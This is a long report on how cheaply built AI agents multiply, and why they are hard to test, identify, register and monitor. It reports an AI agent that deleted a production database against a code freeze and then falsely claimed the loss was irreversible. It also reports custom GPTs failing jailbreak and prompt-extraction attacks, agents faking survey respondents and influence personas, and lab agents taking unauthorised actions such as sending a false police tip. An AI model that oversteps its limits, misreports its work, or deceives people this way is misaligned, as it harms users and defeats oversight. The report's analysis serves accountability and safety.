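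The team in this experiment was rather rigid. Its coders could message each other only if the researchers added a group chat, and its manager could read files but not change them. A looser team might do better without a lead. The experiment also used only Claude models. Because the two goals conflict, the team's programs also cost less to run, so part of the gap reflects a different trade-off rather than a mistake. Few hospitals would accept that trade-off, but the study doesn't show that teams are worse at tasks with one correct answer.

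### A deleted database

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from requests in ordinary English. In July 2025 the agent deleted a production database, which held a customer's live data, despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues cite this as an example of an agent that had seemed capable in testing and then failed in use.

The customer was the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed. That was also wrong. Lemkin got the data back, so the lasting harm was much smaller than it first appeared, but a customer who believed the agent might have given up.

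One incident can't show how often the agent would have done the same thing under the same instructions. If it happened once in a thousand runs, a normal round of testing would probably have missed it. The freeze existed only as an instruction, like a £100 limit that appears only in Robin's policy. Replit responded by separating its agent's development databases from the live ones, which protects the live data however the agent behaves.

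### What builders do and what it costs

The professional teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* mostly keep tasks short and have people check the results, which makes an imperfect agent usable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Checking takes staff time, however, and the agent saves no time if checking its work takes as long as doing the original task.

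Systematic testing is less common. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) reports a survey of 27 companies with AI products. In 19 of them, developers did the testing as a side task, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging the product. Seventeen had little confidence that a model update improved their product. The sample is small, but the uncertainty is understandable because a model's performance also depends on its harness. On 94 tasks from seven companies, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in one harness and 53.5 in another, so a builder can't rely on the model's published score.

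Builders increasingly use coding agents to build other agents, which coding agents so far do badly. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026) gave coding agents a business's records, a simulated client to question and a budget, and asked for a finished customer-service agent. The best coding agent, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents built by experts. The coding agents seldom questioned the client and usually kept the first design that ran. They also wrote tests that repeated their own misunderstandings of the job. A shop owner who misreads the refund policy and then tests Robin against that reading would make the same mistake.

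More computation does not reliably fix the problem either. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort, which lets a model produce more intermediate text before it answers, lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons.

Repeated testing is affordable for common errors but gets more expensive the rarer the error. If an agent completes $n$ independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. The owner would need about 300 runs without a failure to be fairly sure that Robin gets fewer than one refund in a hundred wrong, and about 3,000 for one in a thousand. Kapoor's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that rate the two tests would cost about $550 and $5,500, although a refund conversation should be much cheaper than the coding and research tasks that made up most of those runs.

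The owner would also have to write realistic requests and work out the right answer to each, which is probably the larger expense for a small shop. The result applies only to the version tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name, so Robin could change after passing all 3,000 runs.

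## What cheap construction does to the number and quality of agents

Writing Robin's five sentences takes perhaps ten minutes, while testing Robin properly takes far longer. This difference affects how many agents people make and how well the agents work.

### The price of an agent

Model companies charge by the token, and charge more for output than for input. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* list the same prices for middle and top-level models, and OpenAI also matches the price of Anthropic's cheapest model. The teapot refund took three calls to the model. At about 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens per call, a thousand such refunds cost the following.

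| Models | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | A thousand refund requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $48 |

These figures are rough. A model that reasons at length before answering produces more output, and ten times the output would raise the lowest total to $1.95 and the highest to $156. Discounts for repeated input would lower the totals. Some tools cost more than the model. Both companies charge a cent for a web search, which is about the cost of handling 16 refund requests on the cheapest models.

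At $30 an hour, the ten minutes of writing cost $5, enough to pay for more than 8,000 refund requests at the lowest price. Training is also becoming less available to small builders, since OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users.

At ten minutes each, a thousand personas would take a person about 167 hours to write, or $5,000 of labour at $30 an hour. A cheap model could write them for about ten cents, assuming 200 tokens of instructions and 150 tokens of output per persona. If each persona then posted a thousand short comments, the million comments would cost about $100, assuming 500 tokens of input and 100 of output per comment. The operator would still need accounts to post from, and those could easily cost more than the text.

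Prices are also falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching set scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. OpenAI cut Luna's price by about another 80% three weeks after its launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

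The 13-fold figure averages very different rates. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls about 75-fold a year when a score first becomes possible, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and method. A reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article that some of the fall may also reflect companies selling at a loss.

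Answering refund emails is not a new ability, so the slower rate may be the better guide for Robin. Either way, the cost of a thousand requests would fall from 60 cents to between 5 and 13 cents in a year. The shop's owner would hardly notice the difference, but somebody running a million conversations or wanting agents to work around the clock would.

The computing capacity for such agents is also growing, by a factor of 4.6 in a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In October 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the data centre buildout could support more AI agents than the US has workers, though this is an upper limit rather than a count of existing agents.

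### Why cheap building leaves more agents untested

The model fees for testing Robin are also trivial. At the lowest price, the 300 runs needed to show an error rate below 1% would cost 18 cents. But writing the 300 test cases, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours and cost $750, or 150 times as much as the prompt. *The Price of Progress* found that even the computing cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, while the price of a given level of performance has fallen.

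Suppose an agent would be worth $50 to its builder. If building it means hiring a programmer for $5,000, nobody builds it. At $5 it becomes worth building, but a $750 test still isn't worth paying for. An agent that was worth building for $5,000 is usually worth enough to cover the test as well. So as building gets cheaper, most of the added agents are ones whose builders have no good reason to pay for testing, and the untested share can grow without any builder becoming more careless.

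This calculation counts only the maker's gains and losses. If Robin wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses £38 and the shop keeps it, so the owner has too little reason to pay for tests that would be worth the money overall.

This argument has limits, since an agent that suggests pancake recipes doesn't need 300 test cases. A thousand agents with different jobs would need 25,000 hours of work, more than twelve years for one person, but agents with the same job could share one set of tests. A provider could also test common designs once for everybody. Having a model write the tests would reduce the work further, though the coding agents in Shi and colleagues' experiment did this badly.

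### What happened in the GPT Store

OpenAI's custom GPTs were the first large trial of nearly free construction. The best data on their growth are in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), which sampled 5% of a list of 349,000 GPTs that others had collected by March 2024. Of the 16,717 GPTs in the sample, makers had created nearly 9,000 in the first month after launch and about 12,500 by the end of the second. The pace slowed after 19 January 2024. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) followed three GPT stores for ten months and also found that makers' interest levelled off within five months, although users' interest kept rising.

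Cheap construction therefore produced a burst of new agents, and then other limits slowed growth. Ogundoyin and colleagues suggest that the market was saturated and makers had few ways to earn money. Late in 2025, *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) put the total number of GPTs at three million, but OpenAI had announced the same figure in January 2024, so it is weak evidence about later growth.

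Early studies of the store found signs of poor quality. Zhang and colleagues extracted nearly 90% of the system prompts they tried to get, and reported considerable copying between apps. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,000 GPTs and found some that broke OpenAI's policies, as well as use counts that rose suspiciously fast. It also showed that a maker could build a GPT that inserted malicious links into ordinary answers. These findings are old, but Wu and colleagues tested popular GPTs when the choice of underlying models included GPT-5, and still obtained the hidden instructions in more than 80% of attempts.

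Ogundoyin and colleagues ran the largest attack test. Their paper reports a sample of 14,904 GPTs, but they attacked only about 4,650, because they took just 200 from each of the two catch-all categories that contain most of the store's GPTs. A program sent each of these GPTs a fixed prompt for each of seven attacks. One prompt asked for the GPT's hidden instructions, and another asked for an email that imitated a bank's security team. They also sent the same prompts to eight ordinary ChatGPT models.

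| Attack | Custom GPTs that failed | Ordinary models that failed, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request inside a role-play | 96.5% | 4 |
| Revealing hidden instructions | 92.9% | 0 |
| Writing a phishing email | 91.2% | 0 |
| Writing a message to steal a login | 80.1% | 0 |
| Writing malicious code for a story character | 69.5% | 2 |
| Reverse psychology | 51.4% | 4 |
| Adopting a persona without rules | 6.0% | 1 |

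Outside the catch-all categories, 31.4% of the GPTs failed six of the seven attacks, 2.5% failed all seven and 0.5% resisted all of them. The paper's best-known claim, that over 95% "lack adequate protection", is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't define adequate protection. Revealing a prompt, such as Robin's instructions to be warm, patient and brief, is also much less serious than writing malicious code.

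The phishing row is the most worrying, since all eight ordinary models resisted an attack that worked on nine tenths of the GPTs. But this difference may not measure the effect of customisation. The paper gives a single pass or fail for each ordinary model on each attack. It is also unclear which model the GPTs were running on. The researchers asked a few of them, and those that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, but models are unreliable about their own version. A cleaner test would compare each GPT with an uncustomised one on the same model, several times.

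Deliberate abuse was much rarer. In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues collected 755,297 GPTs from the official store over eight months. Using a language model to score the GPTs and people to review the results, they identified 2,051 (0.27%) as misused, across ten forbidden areas. They will have missed some misuse, so this is better read as a minimum, but even ten times that number would be under 3%. A GPT fails Ogundoyin's test if it writes a phishing email when a stranger asks for one, even if its maker intended it to plan holidays.

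The results of policy compliance audits fall between these extremes. *Towards safer chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025), cited by Ogundoyin and colleagues, tested 782 GPTs. It found that more than half broke OpenAI's usage policies and that popular GPTs complied no better than obscure ones.

Popularity made little difference in the attack tests either. Depending on the attack and category, failure rates ranged from 0.6% to 99.3% among the most popular GPTs and from 1.9% to 98.2% among the least popular. If makers' effort were the main protection, the most popular GPTs would probably do clearly better, because their makers have the most reason to keep working on them. Those makers may have spent their effort on features, or little that they wrote may have been able to help. However, when Wu and colleagues rebuilt some GPTs with a few protective sentences, attacks on them succeeded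 less often.

The store studies fit the prediction that cheap agents go untested, but they don't confirm it. The researchers tested finished GPTs and did not ask the makers what checks they had done, so nobody knows what share was untested or whether it grew. Ogundoyin and colleagues report that the number of vulnerable GPTs rose steeply during the boom. But failure rates were above 90% on several attacks, so that number would almost inevitably rise with the total number of GPTs.

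Later studies won't be able to settle the question using custom GPTs, because OpenAI is retiring them. About 11% of the GPTs in Ogundoyin's sample had already disappeared from the store or become inaccessible by early 2025. Cheap construction has moved to workspace agents, OpenClaw and skill marketplaces.

### Agents that employers didn't approve

An employee can make an agent in an afternoon without telling the IT department. Many of the published figures on unapproved agents come from firms that sell ways to control them. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* (2026), for example, reports that 29% of employees have turned to unapproved agents for work, and a high number helps Microsoft sell its software for finding and managing agents. The figure also measures use rather than construction, and trying a ready-made agent once is different from building one and connecting it to the customer database.

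There is more independent evidence about AI tools in general. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), University of Melbourne researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. KPMG, an accounting firm that sells advice on AI, was a partner in the study, but the university team designed and ran the survey. Most of those employees were probably pasting text into a chatbot. The survey doesn't show how many have since moved on to agents, but if even a small fraction have, large companies will have many agents that nobody approved.

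An unapproved agent can do more damage than an unapproved chatbot because it keeps working. Suppose an employee at a large retailer builds a private version of Robin and connects it to a work email account. The employee then moves to another department, the refund policy changes, and the agent keeps applying the old policy. Banning such agents would also have a drawback, since the employee presumably built this one because the approved tools were slow or missing.

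### One operator with many personas

Some operators want many agents because each one looks like a separate person. In a notorious experiment that ran from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The researchers did not tell users about the experiment until it was over. The invented commenters included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

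According to the researchers' draft, the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as ordinary users' comments did. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after the forum's moderators complained, so the result never went through peer review. The result probably overstates what a crowd of such agents could do elsewhere, because people come to that forum willing to be persuaded and the human comparison includes hasty replies. The study also can't separate the effect of the false identities from that of well-written arguments.

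Fake survey respondents can distort polls without persuading anyone. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood built an agent that took on a demographic persona from a prompt of about 500 words and answered questionnaires consistently with it. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that pollsters use to catch careless or automated answers. Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a human respondent might earn $1.50. In seven national polls taken before the 2024 US election, 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led.

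The last result depends on how close those polls were, and reversing a ten-point lead would take far more fake respondents. Westwood's experiment shows what is possible but does not measure how many respondents are already fake. The incentive is obvious, though, because anyone who is paid the $1.50 for an answer that costs five cents makes a profit, even with no interest in the election.

Influence campaigns on social media have used the same technique with less success so far. Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks* (2025) described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote the posts and decided when each persona should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations*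 (2024) described five campaigns that had used the company's models and rated none above level two on a six-level scale of how far a campaign spreads.

Both companies have a motive to report that they caught the culprits before much happened, and neither can describe campaigns it missed or those that run on open-weight models. Still, the low reach is plausible, because a new account has few followers however good its posts are, and making posts less expensive to produce doesn't change that. Low reach doesn't necessarily mean little effect, since a hundred personas who agree with each other may make a fringe opinion look common to the few people who see them. Measuring that effect would require surveying those people, not just counting likes and shares.

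### How many of Moltbook's agents were people?

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents were supposed to talk while people watched, opened in late January 2026 and within days displayed a count of 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found the site's database exposed on the internet and reported that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

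Even that average is misleading. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register accounts, and Wiz's researcher Gal Nagli said that his own agent had created 500,000 of them. The site also did not check that an account belonged to an AI, so a person could post as an agent with a simple command. Wiz sells security services and gains from such discoveries, but the owner count came directly from the site's records. The 1.5 million figure therefore counts registrations, most of which may never have corresponded to a working agent.

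A registered agent may also post what its owner tells it to. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University used OpenClaw's heartbeat to look for such posts. An agent left alone posts at fairly regular intervals, which a person's instructions disrupt. Li found that none of the site's most famous episodes, such as agents founding a religion, began with a clearly autonomous account, and that four accounts had produced about a third of all comments.

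This method can't distinguish a person who typed the post from one who told an agent what to write about. The scheduler bugs that Shapira's team encountered could also make an autonomous agent look irregular. Shambaugh cited an estimate that people posing as bots were behind 54% of the activity, but that figure probably mixes these cases, and the share of posts that people wrote word for word could be much smaller. Either way, Moltbook is poor evidence of how a million agents behave without human direction.

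### The case for easy building

Most of what people have made with these tools is harmless, and some of it is popular. In Ogundoyin's sample, users had held about 18 million conversations with the GPTs by February 2025 and rated them 4.1 out of 5 on average. That average is biased upward because the ratings come from people who liked a GPT enough to use it, but people rarely use something this much if it is useless. Wu and colleagues mention Consensus, which searches academic papers, and Code Copilot, which helps with programming, each with millions of conversations. The kitchenware shop could never have afforded a programmer to build Robin. Without a mediocre refund agent, a shop owner may have to answer the emails late at night and make mistakes too.

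Some researchers also doubt that a custom agent adds much danger. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the policy violations they found came largely from the underlying models and not from what the makers had written. Part of the attack table supports this conclusion, since the role-play, malicious-code and persona attacks worked on ChatGPT-4 without any customisation. A criminal could therefore have used the ordinary model instead of one from the GPT Store. If most faults are inherited, testing each of several hundred thousand GPTs would mostly find the same ones, and the provider could fix those by improving one model.

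That argument is good for chatbots with a prompt and no tools, but it is weaker for agents, because a harness can change a model's refusals, as DrugAgent did with GPT-5.2. An agent with a payment tool can also cause losses that the model alone could not. The argument is also about one agent and one model, so it leaves out the harms that come from quantity. Each of Westwood's invented respondents gives an ordinary, inoffensive answer, and a provider that inspected any one of them would find nothing to refuse.

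## Why large numbers of small agents are hard to find, test and monitor

A consumer agency could not easily find out how many shops use an agent like Robin to decide on refunds, because no public body has a list. Robin's owner never had to tell anyone about it, the model's provider may know the shop only as an account that sends text, and customers may think they are writing to a member of staff. Moltbook published a count of agents, but it was counting registrations.

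### Agents without a label

Even well-known agents can be hard to recognise as AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer who sets up the agent, such as the owner of the kitchenware shop.

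Websites also have little information for identifying agents. A browser sends a line of text naming itself with each request. Seven of the 30 products publish a stable name and network addresses that a website can check, while six send a name that resembles that of Google's Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent added a digital signature to its requests, which a website can verify with a public key from OpenAI.

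Companies disagree about whether an agent should have to identify itself. Perplexity argues that its assistants work "just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for a user. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent, and later sued. Blocking every unlabelled agent would probably stop many ordinary errands. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, a security company, classed 77.4% of the agent sessions it observed as legitimate, and that 97.7% of those carried no verified statement of what the agent was or whom it represented. The classification is the company's own, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

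### What an identifier would identify

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose agent identifiers. An identifier marks some of an agent's outputs, such as a payment request, to show that an AI was involved and possibly which one. It could link to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the tools, the permissions and the people responsible. If several customers complained about the same agent, a regulator could look up its card and ask the company running it to investigate or shut it down.

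It is not obvious what the identifier should refer to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the model, the configured agent, the running copy and the authority that a person has delegated to it. Robin is a model that thousands of other agents also use, set up with a particular prompt and two tools. On a busy day, the shop's software might run twenty copies of Robin at once. An identifier for the model would be too broad to trace a bad refund, and one for a running copy might disappear a minute later.

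The configured agent seems the natural choice, but its owner can change it at any time. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to claims that others can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. If Robin's owner added "Don't let customers push you around" to the persona, that signature would stay the same. The identity could also include a hash of the prompt, a short string computed from the text that changes if any word does. The hash would reveal the edit but not whether it mattered. If an OpenClaw agent rewrites its own persona file, the hash might change every day.

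Technical standards cover parts of this problem. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidance documents and found none that covers an agent's identity from its creation to its retirement. They rated only one entry, the related systems WIMSE and SPIFFE, as ready for production. These systems can prove which program is running but not what it is allowed to do.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to fill the gaps. Its February 2026 concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, focused on agents inside companies and excluded external agents from untrusted sources. After receiving more than 600 responses, NIST published ten design principles in October that also cover consumer agents. Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, which can be traced to whoever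 launched it. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. NIST has yet to publish its practical guide.

Small agents are the difficult case here too. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that a company may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's agent if the customer has given the agent a password. It is also hard to keep a central list of agents that run on people's own computers.

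### Who would register a hobbyist's agent?

Several proposals go further and call for a public registry. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a national registry of legal entities through which agents would do business. An agent would sign its request with a private key, and the other party would check the signature against the registry in milliseconds. In the US, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A House bill introduced in September 2026 would set standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

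Estonia has drafted a more detailed plan, a bill described in ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. People could register a code for an agent, and a central database would show on whose behalf it acts. The government first meant to include companies and allow several agents per person, but cut this to one agent per private individual, so a shop like Robin's could not have registered its agent. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, called the bill dangerous, partly because it gives agents no login as secure as the national ID card. No ministry had approved the bill by the deadline. The minister still planned to send it to parliament in early November, according to UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents*.

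European Union law already provides for a register of AI systems, but the register covers only certain uses. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) estimates that most agents probably fall outside it.

It is still unclear who would register an agent that somebody made at home in an afternoon. The maker could do it, but would have to know about the duty and has little to gain. A platform for building agents could register them automatically, much as OpenAI had a record of every custom GPT. But Robin's owner used no such platform and connected a model directly to two functions. The model's provider has a record of the shop's account, but an account may run one agent, fifty or none.

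The most promising candidate may be the service an agent needs to act. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could accept only agents with a valid identifier. Robin can't refund anyone without a payment company, so if that company required an identifier, Robin's owner would have a reason to get one. A prototype called *AICID* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems that write scientific papers. Each record names the underlying model and a human operator, and a journal could ask for the identifier when it receives a manuscript.

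This approach would also leave harmless agents alone, since an agent that suggests pancake recipes doesn't need access to a bank. But Chan and colleagues warn that a service that accepts only agents from a few approved companies gives those companies a great deal of power. They suggest free, automatic certificates, like those that Let's Encrypt gives to websites. A hobbyist could get one. However, a certificate would show who is behind an agent but not whether the agent works, and people who intend harm have the least reason to apply honestly.

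### Lists inside companies

A company can at least require its employees to report the agents they build. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends an inventory that records each agent's owner, access and underlying model. Such an inventory is sensible and fairly cheap, but it covers only agents that someone reports or the company can detect.

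Detection is often poor. Stojan describes a Cloud Security Alliance note in which 68% of organisations could not reliably distinguish agents from people in their logs, and 43% let agents use shared accounts. These numbers are rough because the note combines surveys that were funded by security vendors and used different methods. Shared accounts make detection harder. If an employee's private version of Robin logs in with the employee's own password, the log shows an employee answering emails, even after that employee has stopped looking after the agent.

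### Counting the configurations

Finding an agent doesn't show whether it is safe, and testing every agent that people could build quickly becomes impossible. Suppose a building kit offers four models, twelve tools that the builder can switch on or off, and three memory settings. The number of possible agents is

$$4 \times 2^{12} \times 3 = 49{,}152$$

before anybody changes a word of the persona. One more tool would double it.

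Showing with 95% confidence that Robin alone has an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Doing this for every configuration would take about 147 million trials. At the lowest price of a refund request, the model fees would be about $88,000, which a large provider could easily afford. At the $1.84 per run that Kapoor and colleagues paid for harder tasks, the fees would be $271 million. At either price, each combination of tools would need its own test cases.

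Robin's owner uses one configuration and can ignore the rest. The full count of 147 million trials matters to a provider or regulator that wants to vouch for everything people might build with the kit. Even they would not need to run every trial, because many of the 49,152 agents would behave almost identically, but nobody knows in advance which agents would behave differently.

### What needs testing only once

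Ordinary code is the easiest part of an agent to test across many agents at once. If a refund function rejects any amount over £100 without staff approval, it does so whichever model calls it and whatever the persona says. A tester can check this once and reuse the result for every agent with the same function. The same is true of permissions. If an agent's account can only read a calendar, the agent cannot delete it, and a tester can establish this without running any trials.

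Tests of the model alone are useful but more limited. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in a plain chat, agents built on it will often do the same, so one test can reveal a problem in thousands of products. A good result is less informative, because a harness can weaken a model's refusals, as DrugAgent did with GPT-5.2. Chan and colleagues made the general point in 2024 that tests before release can't account for the tools, prompts and further training that others add later.

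A standard shortcut in software testing is to choose a small set of configurations in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For the kit above, that could take little more than a dozen configurations instead of 49,152. The shortcut works well when failures come from one setting or from two that clash. But Willison's lethal trifecta requires three abilities at once, and a set chosen to cover pairs may never combine the three tools that provide them. The shortcut also doesn't cover the persona, which is free text and has no list of settings.

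A platform could instead offer fewer choices. If the kit had three fixed bundles of tools in place of twelve switches, it would have 36 configurations and need about 108,000 trials, which would cost $65 in model fees at the refund price. HubSpot's Breeze, a product for making business agents, already limits choices somewhat by having users fill in fields in a ready-made prompt. Builders would lose some flexibility, and those whose job didn't fit a bundle would probably use another platform.

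### What developers publish about their tests

The AI Agent Index has the best information on how many companies test the whole agent. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 products from 95 candidates and described each in 45 fields. They used public documents and, where they could, demonstrations, but ran no tests of their own. They found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy, so nine of those had published no safety evaluation of the agent.

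Eight of the fields concern safety, including protections, isolation, outside testing and known incidents. Over half of these were empty.

| Type of product | Number | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

The total slightly overstates the secrecy because one of the eight fields is known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found incidents or reported security concerns for only eight products. The other 22 apparently count as gaps, although having no known incidents may be good news. Without that field, about 54% of the fields would be empty.

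A more serious limitation is that unpublished tests don't show up, and a company may have tested its agent thoroughly but kept the results to itself. The researchers gave all the developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and just four offered substantive comments. Customers therefore can't tell a careful company from a careless one, even if many are careful. Developers don't seem reluctant to publish in general, since they shared far more about what their products can do. Staufer calls this imbalance a weak form of "safety washing" in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026).

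The figures provide little direct evidence about small builders. The Index included a product only if it drew heavy public interest or its developer was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. Robin would fall far short of these criteria. The Index does include platforms on which small firms build, such as Zapier and n8n, but the researchers assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, not the agents customers had actually made. Small builders probably publish even less, because most have nowhere to publish and nobody asks them to. But a shop owner who knows every product might test a refund agent better than a platform could.

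Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting isn't enough and that structured requirements may be necessary. They want evaluations to cover the tools an agent uses as well as its conversation. This has begun for the four products that have their own safety documents. Requiring such a document for every small agent would be disproportionate, but a platform could reasonably publish evaluation results for its most common designs.

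### What a provider can see

Monitoring might catch some of the failures that testing misses, and Chan and colleagues describe two forms of it. Real-time monitoring uses software to check an agent's activity as it happens and pause anything suspicious, as a bank does with an odd card payment. It is best suited to enforcing clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending out certain data. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that someone can investigate later, and they are more useful for harms that build up slowly.

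Robin's provider is in a good position to do both, up to a point. It receives everything the harness sends to the model, and it can see the model's request to refund £38 for order 4417. It can't see the refund function's code, the limits set there or the state of the teapot. If Robin wrongly tells a customer that the deadline has passed, the exchange looks to the provider like any other polite refusal of a refund.

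A provider sees even less when an operator divides the work among several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Chan and colleagues note that each company's share may look too minor to justify monitoring. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the company that trained it may see none of its activity. Cloud companies could notice very large deployments and ask what they are for, but a hobbyist's agent uses too little computing power to stand out.

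Some harms, such as Westwood's invented survey respondents, are also invisible in any one conversation. Chan and colleagues suggest that monitors could use agent identifiers to follow groups of agents, such as several that raise prices together. That would require widely used identifiers and monitors that share data, and neither exists yet on any scale.

More monitoring means less privacy. Robin's logs contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and a personal assistant's logs could cover most of somebody's life. Some business customers pay for services that keep no logs. Chan and colleagues think such services can be compatible with real-time checks, but without a log, nobody can later find out why an agent did what it did. They suggest collecting more data from agents that do risky work and limiting who can see the details. For a small refund agent, that would probably mean keeping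 very little.

### The same few models underneath

Because so many agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the three companies that make these models have unusual influence over agents they have never heard of. If OpenAI improves a model's resistance to planted instructions, every agent built on that model may benefit without its builder doing anything. Evaluators can also concentrate on a handful of models, which partly offsets the difficulty of testing the 49,152 configurations.

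Agents built on the same model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 shops each have an agent that breaks down on one day in a hundred. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten shops have trouble on a typical day. If they all come from a fault in the shared model, all 1,000 shops have trouble on the same day, about once every hundred days. The average number of breakdowns is the same, but the shops' staff and customers would experience the second case very differently. Real agents would fall somewhere in between, because their prompts and tools differ.

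Staufer and colleagues mention outages, price changes and declines in safety as possible shared failures. Nine of the 30 products let users choose among providers, which should help during an outage. Switching helps less with safety, because Reani and colleagues found that a persona one model refuses to play may work fully in another. A shop that switched models in a hurry would therefore be running an untested agent.

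### What providers report detecting

Providers do catch some misuse. Anthropic found the service that ran more than 100 political personas through Claude, and OpenAI has described several influence campaigns that used its models. These reports show that a provider can sometimes connect many small agents to one operator, but not how often it succeeds. Measuring that would take a test in which outsiders, with the provider's permission, run a known number of harmful agents and count how many the provider notices.

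Incidents at AI companies suggest how hard it is to monitor agents. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which their agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. The article's author counted more than 80. About half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party. Anthropic said a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach there 84 days after it happened, although that delay may include time spent investigating.

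The author's company sells security services and benefits when people are alarmed, but the 72-day figure comes from Anthropic. The incidents happened in the AI companies' own training and tests, where the companies should have had more information than they get about a customer's agent. They may monitor customers' traffic with different and better systems, so these delays don't directly show how long it would take to detect a problem with a customer's agent. Still, it would be surprising if a provider noticed a false tip from a hobbyist's agent much sooner.

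The website or service that an agent acts on sometimes has the better record of what the agent did. The TechRadar article advises companies to rely on their own systems' logs and to treat an agent's account of its actions as unverified. Shambaugh could reconstruct MJ Rathbun's activity because GitHub had recorded it. But the target needed technical skill to do this, and the attack was already online by then.

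## Who answers for an assembled agent

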